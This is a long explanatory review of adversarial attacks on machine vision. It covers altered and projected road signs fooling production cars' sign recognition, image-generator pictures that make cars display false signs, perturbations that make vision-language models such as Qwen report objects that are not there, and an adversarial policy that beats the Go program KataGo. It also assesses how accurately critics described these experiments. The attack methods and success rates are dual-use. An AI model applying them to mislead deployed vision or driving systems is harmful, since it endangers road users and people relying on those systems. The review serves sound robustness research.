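In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported the best-known test, which used a camera system made by Mobileye. McAfee said the system was in more than 40 million vehicles. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* describes how a strip of black tape across the 3 on a 35 mph sign made two 2016 Teslas read it as 85, and the cruise control then accelerated. This is closer than the stickers to what the popular warnings described, because a car acted on the wrong reading. But Tesla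 had stopped using Mobileye's cameras by the time of McAfee's report, and ITPro reported that the tape failed on newer models.

Mobileye responded, as quoted by Fortune (2020), that autonomous vehicles would not rely on cameras alone but would check them against other data, such as maps. That would be a sensible precaution, but many drivers' cars may not have had it. Researchers later looked through the websites and manuals of 13 leading brands with sign recognition and found evidence of a source other than the camera for only one.

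Other attacks on cars had little to do with altered signs. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes how a team at Ben-Gurion University used a projector on a drone to show a false sign to a Mobileye system in a Renault. The system told the driver the limit was 90 km/h when it was 30, but it could not control the car. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent set off a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing its camera a screen of noise, according to Morgulis and colleagues. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes experiments in which false road markings led Tesla's Autopilot into the oncoming lane.

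### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, because tests on a single car could not show whether the attacks worked on cars in general. They presented the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The four came from a list of five (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but the researchers did not say which results belonged to which car. Only two of the four could recognise stop signs.

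Wang and colleagues chose three sign-hiding methods that had already transferred between research models. The sticker team published the first in 2018, Zhao and colleagues the second in 2019, and Jia and colleagues the third in 2022. Wang's team used two public detectors to calculate each attack and tried it on every sign function the cars offered, for a total of 30 combinations. Each car drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

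| Method | Success the original paper reported on other research models | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker team, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, and each worked three times out of three. One used the sticker team's method, so a later version of their attack did fool a production car, but it did not make the car read the sign as a speed limit. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that turn one sign into another, which is what the 2017 stickers had done to the small network.

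The 28 failures are good evidence that an attack's success in the laboratory does little to predict whether it will work on a particular car. The method with the best reported transfer did worst here, although Jia and colleagues had fooled an unnamed car with it. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks, and some of the failures could be due to the copies. However, the copies worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the detectors they were made for.

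Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That seems too high, because they counted every car the five brands sold but tested at most one model from each.

### What a car remembers

A car that detects a stop sign should keep it in memory if a lorry then blocks the view. Wang and colleagues tested whether production cars do this by showing a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past the spot. Three of the four car models still reacted as if the sign were there. One second of viewing was enough, and the cars cleared the sign from memory only after passing its former location.

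This makes a sign harder to hide. A hiding attack has to work every time the camera could register the sign, because one correct detection puts it in the car's memory. An attack that invents a sign has to work only once. If there are k such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, then

chance that a real sign stays hidden = pᵏ

chance that a false sign appears = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 50%, the two chances quickly move apart:

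| Moments when the car could register a sign | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

Earlier studies usually averaged results over video frames. That average is 50% in every row, so it doesn't distinguish a useless attack from one that is nearly certain to work.

A car has roughly d/(v · t) chances to register the sign, where d is the distance over which its camera can see the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time needed to register it. If d is 30 metres and t is one second, a car at 5 mph has about 13 chances, while a car at 30 mph has about two. An attack that works 80% of the time at each chance would hide the sign from the slower car only 5.5% of the time, but from the faster one 64% of the time. The low speed in the car park may therefore have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

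The formula also treats the moments as independent, but neighbouring views of one sign are similar, so an attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. This makes hiding a sign easier than the formula implies, and inventing one harder. Inventing a sign is still no harder than hiding one if both attacks have the same success rate at each moment.

Memory of signs does not explain which of the four cars were fooled. Both successful attacks fooled the same car, which was one of the three that remembered signs, and the car without this memory still displayed the stop sign in all six combinations. Some other difference between the systems must have mattered more in these tests, and Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor.

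Another problem is that their scoring counts an attack as failed even if the car detects the sign too late to stop. When they tried the sticker team's method on the detector it was made for, it hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Allowing for memory reduced the method's score from 56.8% to 6.6%, because the car would almost certainly detect the sign before passing it. But a car at 30 mph covers the last 10 metres in about three-quarters of a second, so if the sign first appeared on the dashboard then, neither a driver nor an automatic brake could stop the car in time.

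Even so, memory can make a car safer than the network inside it. It serves as a backup, like the second brake on a bicycle, which Marcus and Davis recommended as a model for AI, and it works even if the car doesn't understand what a stop sign is for. But memory also makes the car more vulnerable to false signs.

### Signs that are not there

The attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) exploits this. It uses an image generator to make pictures that people see as logos or street art, some with pandas, but that a detector identifies as road signs. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

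Ma and colleagues tested the pictures on production cars from two leading brands they did not name. They made one kind of picture for a 5 km/h speed limit and another for a "Children Crossing" sign, and placed them in front of the car or to the side. Each car passed ten times in each arrangement while a researcher in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory so that a success in one run could not carry over into the next. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs overall.

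This is much stronger evidence than the 2017 study provided that an attacker could mislead a car on the road, but it still concerns only what the car displayed. The researchers tested emergency braking only in a simulator, with false stop signs. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs with the new pictures and in none with older attacks, apparently because it recognised the new pictures from farther away.

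When 121 people looked at the pictures, 21% thought they contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

Ma and colleagues also asked the image generator for stop signs with one feature missing, and showed the results to 100 people and to a detector. People recognised 19% of the signs that lacked the word "STOP", while the detector recognised 82%. For signs that lacked the usual shape, the figures were 35% and 62%. The detector evidently depended less on the word than people did. This fits the critics' view that a network can apply a label without relying on what makes a sign meaningful to a driver. But shape and colour are also part of a stop sign's design, and a driver abroad may rely on them when the word is in an unfamiliar language.

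Other recent work remains in the laboratory. *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025) tested altered signs printed on A4 paper, with some photographs taken from half a metre away. It targeted research classifiers, including one with the same name as the sticker team's network for German signs.

Researchers staged all of these attacks as experiments. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, includes IEEE Spectrum's article on the stickers, but the article describes the original experiment and reports no accident.

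## Whether the weakness marked a limit on what AI could do

Some critics expected deep learning to stall for the same reason that its classifiers were easy to fool. Chollet, the most definite of them, wrote in his 2017 post that deep-learning models could not program, plan for the long term or apply the scientific method, however much data they had. Marcus was more guarded. He suggested in his 2018 appraisal that deep learning might be nearing its limits and would need to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence.

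If AI systems were both easy to fool and limited in what they could do because they lacked a grasp of concepts, they should not have become far more capable while staying easy to fool. Networks that are hard to fool should also sort pictures much as people do. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check both predictions.

### Where the defences stand

Adversarial training is still the most widely studied defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. In July 2026 Bunzel compared the top entries with the best undefended models.

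| Pictures, and largest change to each colour value | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best undefended model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps out of 255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

An ordinary network scores close to zero under such attacks, so these defences help a lot. But the top ImageNet model on the leaderboard still gets about 38% of pictures wrong under attack, compared with 21% without one. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

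A model that is not among those entries did better on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. It labelled 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly and 71.0% of attacked ones, which still seems to be the record for robust accuracy. They also trained smaller versions, which show how the two kinds of accuracy change with scale. The robust figures below come from a single attack, so they are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

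| Network | Training pictures | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.3 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 1.3 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Medium | 400 million more | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Large | 1.3 billion more | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Robustness and competence rise together here. From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by 15.7 points on attacked pictures and 10.3 points on unaltered ones, with nearly 80 times as much computing. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. The trade-off between the two remains, since the best undefended model is still seven points more accurate on unaltered pictures than their best model.

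The same study also bears on Marcus's idea that training only enlarges the region in which a network works. On that view, a network trained against one kind of change should gain little against others. The researchers trained their network only against changes that move every colour value by a few steps. They then tested it against changes whose sum was limited, which would let an attacker turn 75 of a picture's 150,528 numbers from their lowest value to their highest and leave the rest alone. The network got 46.7% of those pictures right, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier model trained in the same way. So the resistance carries over in part, and does so better at larger scale. But these are still small changes of a mathematically similar sort, so the result is little evidence of how a network would handle a picture of an overturned bus.

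Perfect robust accuracy would be the wrong target, because some attacks make people mislabel pictures too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that people would label 90.46% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The participants saw only the 2,629 altered pictures, out of 10,000, that a leading hardened network had got wrong. Their accuracy on these was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. The estimate assumes that they would have labeled the other 7,371 correctly, which makes it slightly too high. If about 90% is right for people, the best hardened network on the leaderboard is still some 15 points lower after a decade of work, even though the pictures are small and fall into only ten categories.

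### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many current models accept an image and a question and reply in sentences, which gives them more opportunity than a classifier to use knowledge about the world. If such knowledge protects people from being fooled, it might protect these models too.

So far it has not protected models that researchers could attack with full access. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, a small research model that joins a picture-reading network to a language model. Averaged over four sets of questions, it answered correctly 54.55% of the time on ordinary pictures and never on pictures altered by up to 8 steps. A hardened version scored 49.4% on ordinary pictures and 30.2% under attack.

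Adversarial training alone lowered the ordinary LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered pictures to 36.5%, and the model still got nothing right under attack. The training helped only when the vision network was already robust, and the best robust networks had learned from captioned pictures. Malik and colleagues think the captions mattered more than scale. The critics might welcome that view, since a caption contains more human knowledge than a label. But the label-only network was also smaller and had learned from far fewer pictures, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

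In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tried to make two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models report an object other than the one in the picture. The larger, newer model did no better. They counted an attempt as complete only if the model named the false object as the main one, confirmed that it was there and denied that the real one was.

| Largest change to each colour value | Qwen2.5-VL fooled completely | Qwen3-VL fooled completely |
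|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | 6.8% | 8.7% |
| 4 steps | 33.0% | 38.2% |
| 8 steps | 66.1% | 64.4% |

The newer model was about as easy to fool as its predecessor, although the two process images with different networks. With changes of 4 steps, Qwen3-VL's answers also affirmed in about 81% of cases that the false object was present, even where they still mentioned the real one.

The captioning model's mistakes read like good descriptions. When a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps was altered towards a photograph of a tabby cat, the model described a tabby cat lying on stone steps. Its language half had apparently combined contradictory evidence into one sensible scene. This example illustrates Chollet's warning about good captions better than the panda does, because nothing in the caption would make a reader suspicious.

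Zhang and colleagues had full access to both models and did not require the changes to survive compression or resizing, so their figures measure a weakness, not a practical threat. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the strongest commercial models, whose makers keep the parameters private. Cruder tests have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap in Adversarial Defenses Against Vision-Language Model-Based Plagiarism* (2026), researchers altered the diagrams in exam questions to stop students from cheating with AI. The alterations hurt smaller commercial models proportionally more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model of 2025. On one set of logic diagrams, Gemini's most frequent answer was right for 90% of the original questions and 100% of the altered ones, but a stricter measure of its consistency across attempts fell from 90% to 70%. More capable models may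 well cope better with changes that aren't calculated specifically for them, as the larger networks did on ordinary pictures, but it is unknown how they would handle changes that are.

### A Go program that an amateur can beat

The clearest case of great ability without robustness comes from the board game Go and involves no photographs. Players take turns placing stones, and a player removes a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human player.

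In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described a program they had trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. Its best strategy was to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surround KataGo's ring. KataGo seemed to rate the ring as safe and played elsewhere until it was too late to save it.

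Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the strategy and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a bot that ran KataGo, without a computer's help during play. No one could carry out the panda attack unaided, because a person can neither see nor draw the perturbation.

This supports the critics better than most of the pictures do. Whether a group can be captured depends on the empty points around it, not on whether it forms a ring. A player who understands this rule applies it as readily to rings as to lines, but KataGo judges rings badly even though it judges ordinary groups superbly. Marcus's explanation of the overturned bus fits well here. KataGo may have learned what usually accompanies a safe group rather than what makes a group safe. A shortage of examples or the lack of a body cannot explain the failure, because KataGo could generate as many games as its developers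 had time for, and everything in Go is on the board.

Later repairs closed particular holes without curing the problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues, tested three of them by training a new attacker against each:

| Repair | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of the losing positions | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
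| A new program with a different kind of network | 78% |

The repaired programs could handle the attacks they had trained on. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to recognise some dangerous rings without learning what makes a ring dangerous in general. The networks in Marcus's early experiment showed the same pattern when they copied even numbers but failed on odd ones.

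Despite this gap in its knowledge, KataGo surpassed every human player in ordinary games. Human champions also have weaknesses, which programs like KataGo exploit in nearly every game, but people don't conclude that the champions don't know what a group is. The ring is different because a beginner can understand the danger once someone points it out. KataGo's victories gave no reason to expect its defeats, which on their own would have made it look much weaker than it was.

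### Proofs and perception

Outside games, the forecast that AI would reach a limit has held up poorly. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the volunteers who maintain Lean confirmed it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

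This contradicts Chollet's list of things that deep learning could not do, which began with programming. A defender could say that he meant a network that turns an input into an output in one smooth pass, whereas the systems of 2026 write out long chains of intermediate steps, run programs and correct themselves. Chollet had also expected progress to come from models that worked more like programs. This is a fair account of what he meant in 2017, but deep networks remain central to these systems, and he had said that more data would not help.

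We can learn very little about perception from the proof, because Claude did not have to recognise anything in a photograph to find it. The tests on LLaVA and Qwen show that a model can discuss a picture fluently and still misread it after a tiny change. It would also be wrong to infer from the proof that GoogLeNet understood pandas, since GoogLeNet was a far smaller network with a different design and had learned only to match photographs with a thousand labels.

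An unreliable system can also produce reliable results in mathematics, because a proof checker can reject a hundred faulty steps and keep the one good one. No program can similarly verify that a cat is present when Qwen3-VL identifies one in an image. A weakness that shows up once in a million cases might therefore matter little when a model searches for proofs but a great deal when the same model drives a car.

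So the vulnerability did not mark a general limit on what AI could do. It may still limit what people can safely leave to AI unchecked, and the Go results suggest that great ability alone does not remove that limit.

### Robust networks that disagree with people

The other expectation was that a network that is hard to fool would have categories more like ours. Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues gave this some support, since images of animals altered using robust networks changed what people saw. Reznik and colleagues tested the expectation in 2026 with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers.

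The researchers took two classifiers at a time and gave each a different target label, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A search then adjusted the settings of an image generator until it produced a picture that the first classifier labeled a lion and the second a race car, both with high probability. Because the generator had learned from photographs, the pictures contained object-like forms rather than static. The researchers made 1,008 of them, using eight categories. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture.

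| Whose answers the researchers compared with a viewer's | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made to set it against another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The majority of the other nine viewers | The same | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made with two of the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| Each of 17 further robust classifiers | All | 60.7% to 73.2% |

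The results in the top row are no better than chance, even for the pictures on which all ten viewers agreed and the choices that viewers called certain. The design accounts for much of this apparent failure. The two classifiers behind each picture always disagreed, and viewers could choose only between those two labels, so every choice matched one classifier and contradicted the other. The four scores therefore had to average about 50% whatever people chose.

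The design did not determine in advance whether one classifier would do much better than its rivals. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers who judged the pictures as one of the classifiers did, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With real viewers, none of the four did much better than the others. The results support the conclusion that none of these classifiers judges pictures noticeably more like people than the others do, and that a determined search can find many pictures that any one of them classifies differently from people.

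The 17 further classifiers better show how far robust networks and people differ, because nobody had made the pictures to fool them specifically. On average, a classifier agreed with a viewer 67.3% of the time, two viewers agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, and two classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time. The classifiers therefore don't share a single non-human way of sorting these pictures. The more robust ones didn't agree with people more, but a comparison of 17 networks that are all fairly robust could easily miss a modest link.

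Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to adversarial training, which requires a network to keep its answer steady within a small distance of each training photograph but gives no direct guidance about images farther away. This fits the finding of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli that even robust networks label a far wider range of images as cats than real cat photographs cover. A network can therefore be robust near known examples and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places than people would.

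Comparisons with brains also count against a simple link between competence and human-like vision. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used recordings from the visual cortex of two macaque monkeys. For each picture, they measured how strongly a monkey's neural activity favoured one category over another, such as boat over car, and correlated this with the same measure for a network. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys, but averaged only 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 ImageNet networks. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to resemble the monkeys less (a correlation of −0.70). Adversarial training made networks more like one another but no more like the monkeys.

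Two monkeys with about a hundred recorded neurons each are a narrow basis for a claim about brains, and earlier work with a different measure had found that more accurate networks were more brain-like. Behavioural results are more favourable to newer models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes that people and networks make on blurred, faded and otherwise distorted photographs. Models trained on pictures and text together made the most human-like mistakes across moderate and severe distortions, but no model's errors resembled a person's as closely as people's errors resembled each other's.

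### What the critics can still argue

The critics' best reply is that they were right about how networks would fail, even where they were wrong about how far AI would get. They had said that networks would do well on most cases and fail on unusual ones in ways no person would. KataGo is a clear example, and it was already superhuman at Go when researchers found the ring attack. On this view, the famous pictures were a warning that high scores don't show what a system has learned, not a measure of how much AI could achieve. The warning matters more for a system that people have good reason to rely on.

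Marcus can add that he expected deep learning to need help, not to be useless. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certain because it was verified in Lean, which applies explicit logical rules and is the kind of tool he had wanted developers to combine with neural networks. This defense is only partly fair, because the ideas in the proof came from a neural network, and Marcus had doubted that networks could get far beyond their training examples.

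Marcus was still making that argument in June 2025, in an essay called *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (LLMs are large language models, which power chatbots). It discussed an Apple study in which models that reason step by step solved small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves discs between pegs, but failed on larger ones. Marcus saw this as the same failure outside the training range that he had described in the 1990s. The essay's title looks premature given the mathematics of the following year, which included a proof that no one had found in more than 160 years and that was therefore not in any model's training data.

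He could answer that the proof might combine known methods in a new way and so still fall within the range of the examples. It is hard to say what evidence would count against that answer. In his experiment, the boundary between even and odd numbers was clear. For a model trained on a large part of what people have written, nobody can say in advance what the examples cover, and a critic who decides afterwards can treat every success as covered by them and every failure as outside their range.

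This objection applies less to Mitchell's position, because she had left open whether a lack of humanlike understanding made such failures inevitable. Her later description of AI as an alien intelligence fits a system that proves theorems but loses at Go to a ring of stones, and it fits robust classifiers that disagree with people about a third of the time on strange pictures. But it would also fit a system with fewer weaknesses than people, as long as those weaknesses were different, so it gives no reason to expect AI to stop improving.

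## How accurately the critics reported the experiments

Most of what the critics wrote about the famous pictures agrees with the papers they cited. Marcus, for example, correctly wrote in 2018 that a network had mistaken lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs, and he did not claim that a car had misread them. Marcus and Davis describe the sign the same way on the web page for their book. The critics made a few factual slips, but they more often misled readers by leaving things out or by grouping different kinds of failure together.

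### The stop sign that became a yield sign

The clearest slip is in Mitchell's essay, where she wrote that hackers could alter a stop sign with stickers so that a self-driving car's vision system would "mistake it as a yield sign". She cited Eykholt and colleagues, who had tested a small network of their own and were trying to make it classify the sign as "Speed Limit 45". The network ranked "Yield" first for only one of the 15 photographs of the sign with LOVE and HATE stickers. That photograph was taken from five feet away at a 45-degree angle, and the network gave "Yield" 21% confidence and "Stop" 20%. When the stickers were black and white rectangles, "Yield" was never among the network's top two choices.

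The yield sign may come from an earlier study. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) printed two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to people. They had altered one so that a network would label it a yield sign, and they warned that such a picture could make "a car without failsafes" behave dangerously. Mitchell may have combined their yield sign and car with the stickers from the study she cited. This is a guess, because her reference list does not include Papernot and colleagues, and she could have taken the yield sign from a news report.

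Papernot and colleagues had edited an image file, and wrote only that it was "conceivable" that someone could do the same with stickers or paint. They had trained the target network themselves on photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign. They attacked it through a substitute network, using only the labels the target returned, and at one strength of change the target misclassified 64% to 69% of the altered images. The other group put stickers on a real sign but needed full access to the network. A reader of Mitchell's sentence could easily imagine someone using stickers to fool a network without inside access, which neither group had done.

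Her wrong label makes the experiment sound less dangerous than it was, since a driver who mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign still slows down, but her mention of a self-driving car exaggerates the danger. The qualifier "in principle" partly excuses that mention, because she was describing what hackers could do, not what anyone had done. But in the same sentence she wrote of "the ease" with which they could do it, although Eykholt and colleagues had needed the network's parameters and had cropped the pictures by hand.

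She was right to call the stickers inconspicuous, a word that Eykholt and colleagues also used. They had themselves encouraged the extrapolation to real cars, writing that an attack that succeeded in both their stationary and drive-by tests was "likely to be successful in commonly experienced physical conditions for cars".

### A gradient and some foam

In a post on the Keras blog, Chollet explains the panda image as a photograph with a "gibbon" gradient added. The method published in 2014 did not aim at a chosen label, and Papernot and colleagues, including Goodfellow, note that researchers added that ability later. But OpenAI describes the panda image the same way Chollet does, so he may have been right about it.

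In his Nautilus essay on symbols, Marcus described the baseball that a network classified as an espresso as "foam-covered", and the page for *Rebooting AI* also lists "a baseball with foam". Athalye and colleagues had changed only the colours printed on the ball. The error weakens Marcus's own example, because "espresso" is a more understandable answer if the ball has coffee foam on it.

### Different failures under one heading

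In his 2018 appraisal, Marcus listed deliberate attacks and ordinary mistakes together as one weakness. Chollet moved directly from a captioning program's failures to the panda, as if the panda were a clearer case of the same thing. Mitchell mostly kept the two kinds of failure apart, as did Marcus in his Nautilus essay, where he contrasted "contrived stimuli" such as the baseball with real photographs.

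Specialists had already separated some of these failures. In his 2015 list of misconceptions, Goodfellow distinguished adversarial examples, which start from a real picture, from "rubbish class examples" such as the fooling images, which belong to no class. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* separates imperceptible attacks from oversensitivity to context. It illustrates the second with a picture of a monkey in the jungle with a guitar pasted in. The network classified the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird, presumably because people carry guitars more often than monkeys do, and jungles contain more birds than guitars.

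| Failure | Example | What a person sees | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible change | Panda labelled a gibbon | An ordinary panda | Calculated it from the network's gradient |
| Visible pattern on an object | Turtle, stop sign | The object, oddly coloured or defaced | Calculated it from the gradient |
| Meaningless pattern | Stripes labelled a school bus | Stripes | Bred it over thousands of generations |
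| Object in an odd place | Elephant in a living room | An elephant in a living room | Pasted it in and moved it around |
| Object in an odd pose | Overturned school bus | An overturned school bus | Tried random poses and looked through photographs |

The last two kinds are the best evidence about understanding, because a person can see everything unusual in the picture and knows that it does not matter. Knowing what a bus is includes knowing that it is still a bus when it tips over. The panda is weaker evidence because people get it right partly by not seeing the change.

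### The elephant

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it at different positions in a photograph of a living room, and ran an object detector on each result. According to Mitchell, an elephant in the corner of the room caused vision programs "to suddenly misclassify other objects". This is roughly right, since in one of the published examples the detector relabelled a chair as a couch, though more often it stopped reporting a cup or a book. Mitchell left out the stranger result that the detector failed to report the elephant itself in five of the eleven positions shown, and in another called it a chair.

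The detector may have made these errors because its training photographs contained no elephants in living rooms, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to a new place within the same photograph. The detector still made errors. It labeled the foot of a cow near a television a "remote", and part of a plant near someone's hand a handbag or a cup.

The effect on other objects was less common than Mitchell's summary implies. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured it on 29 pictures, moving the pasted object five pixels at a time. They scored each version by how well the detector's boxes and labels for the original objects matched those from before, with 1 for a perfect match. Among positions where the pasted object covered none of the others, the score fell below 0.5 at only 4.5%. That test is too lenient, because a scene with five objects can lose one and still score 0.8. A threshold of 0.95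 would catch the loss of any object in a scene with fewer than twenty, and the score fell below it at 9% of these positions. Objects that were not covered therefore disappeared or changed label at no more than about 9% of positions, which is still far more often than random noise would produce a panda-style error.

Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is that a detector mixes information about an object with information about its surroundings. They tested this on a half-hidden cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label. When they also blanked out everything inside the box except the cat, the label became "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". This fits Marcus's complaint that networks fail to separate an object from what merely accompanies it.

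Other possible causes have less to do with concepts. A detector discards a box that overlaps a stronger one. When a pasted object hides the stronger one, the discarded box can reappear, and the change can spread to other boxes. Pasting also leaves sharp edges that ordinary photographs do not have. Odd settings also affect people, who recognise objects out of context but take longer to do it, as Rosenfeld and colleagues note.

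### The overturned bus

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought 3D models of 30 familiar objects, 20 of them vehicles and most of the others found in the street. They first tested InceptionV3 on ordinary views of the models, and it labelled 83.23% correctly, slightly better than its score on ImageNet photographs. Then they turned the models to random angles and moved them around in front of the camera. For the median object, InceptionV3 labelled 3.09% of these pictures correctly. Tilting an object about eight degrees from a pose that InceptionV3 had labelled correctly could be enough to make it give the wrong label.

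The 3.09% figure understates how well the network would perform on a road. Random sampling gives an upside-down fire engine as much weight as one on its wheels, and many of the random positions were much farther from the camera than the ordinary views. Alcorn and colleagues describe many of the mislabelled pictures as recognisable to people, but a fair comparison would require testing people on the same random poses. The network's confidence was also usually low, with a median of 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, so a system that ignored low-confidence labels would have avoided many of the errors.

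Marcus quoted the paper by Alcorn and colleagues accurately and was right that some of its pictures were real photographs, including the bus on its side that a network labelled a snowplow. Alcorn and colleagues also collected 150 photographs from the internet that InceptionV3 had misclassified. They chose these photographs because of the errors, so the collection shows that such errors happen without an attacker, but not how often.

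The study gives less support to Marcus's explanation that the network had confused snowplows with the snow that usually surrounds them. In the main experiments, Alcorn and colleagues put every object on a plain grey background so that only the object could affect the label. InceptionV3 still gave wrong answers for nearly every pose, and the 30 objects together received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. An odd pose can therefore cause an error without any snow. Snow may still have determined which wrong label the network gave to that photograph.

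Marcus did not mention another result in the paper that would have supported his argument better. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on random poses of their 30 objects, and its error rate on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same categories, the rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. A network that had seen one model of a vehicle from every side mostly failed on a different model of the same kind of vehicle, as Marcus's idea of a training space predicts. But the test was hard, because a network trained on so few objects can do well in training by memorising them, and Alcorn and colleagues thought that using many more objects might help.

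They also reported that 99.9% of the poses that InceptionV3 had confidently mislabelled fooled AlexNet too. This is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet got almost every random pose wrong anyway. The result for the detector YOLOv3 is more informative, because it got 75.5% of those mislabelled poses wrong, compared with about 19% of the poses that InceptionV3 had confidently recognised.

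Marcus called the paper's conclusions "exactly right," but he wanted to combine deep learning with symbols, whereas Alcorn and colleagues suggested giving networks information about three-dimensional shape. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the study on the boundary between adversarial attacks and unfamiliar inputs, and classes it as a white-box attack. The white-box label fits only part of the work, because the 3.09% figure came from random poses, which can be found without gradients.

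Marcus continued to mix the two kinds of failure. In a later Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he cited the overturned bus alongside an apple that a system had labelled an iPod because someone had placed a piece of paper reading "iPod" in front of it.

### What the critics left out

Neither Marcus's appraisal nor Mitchell's essay mentioned that the researchers who made the turtle and the stickered sign had full access to the networks they fooled. That access matters to Mitchell's warning about hackers, but much less to whether a network understands what it sees, because the network's answer is equally wrong however someone found the picture.

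Specialists disagreed about how much access an attacker needs. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, complained in KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws* that press reports had "occasionally distorted the results". He pointed out that a spammer cannot look inside Google's spam filter, and concluded that such attacks might not always be realistic. Goodfellow disagreed in the comments, and the site's editor asked him to expand his remarks into an article. The resulting article lists eight misconceptions, including the belief that an attacker must have access to the model.

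Papernot and colleagues soon supported Goodfellow with an experiment. They had a commercial service build a digit classifier, then drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and used them to start training a substitute for it. Of their altered digits, 78.72% fooled the service's classifier. But Eykholt and colleagues called it an open question whether their sticker attack would work without access to the target classifier.

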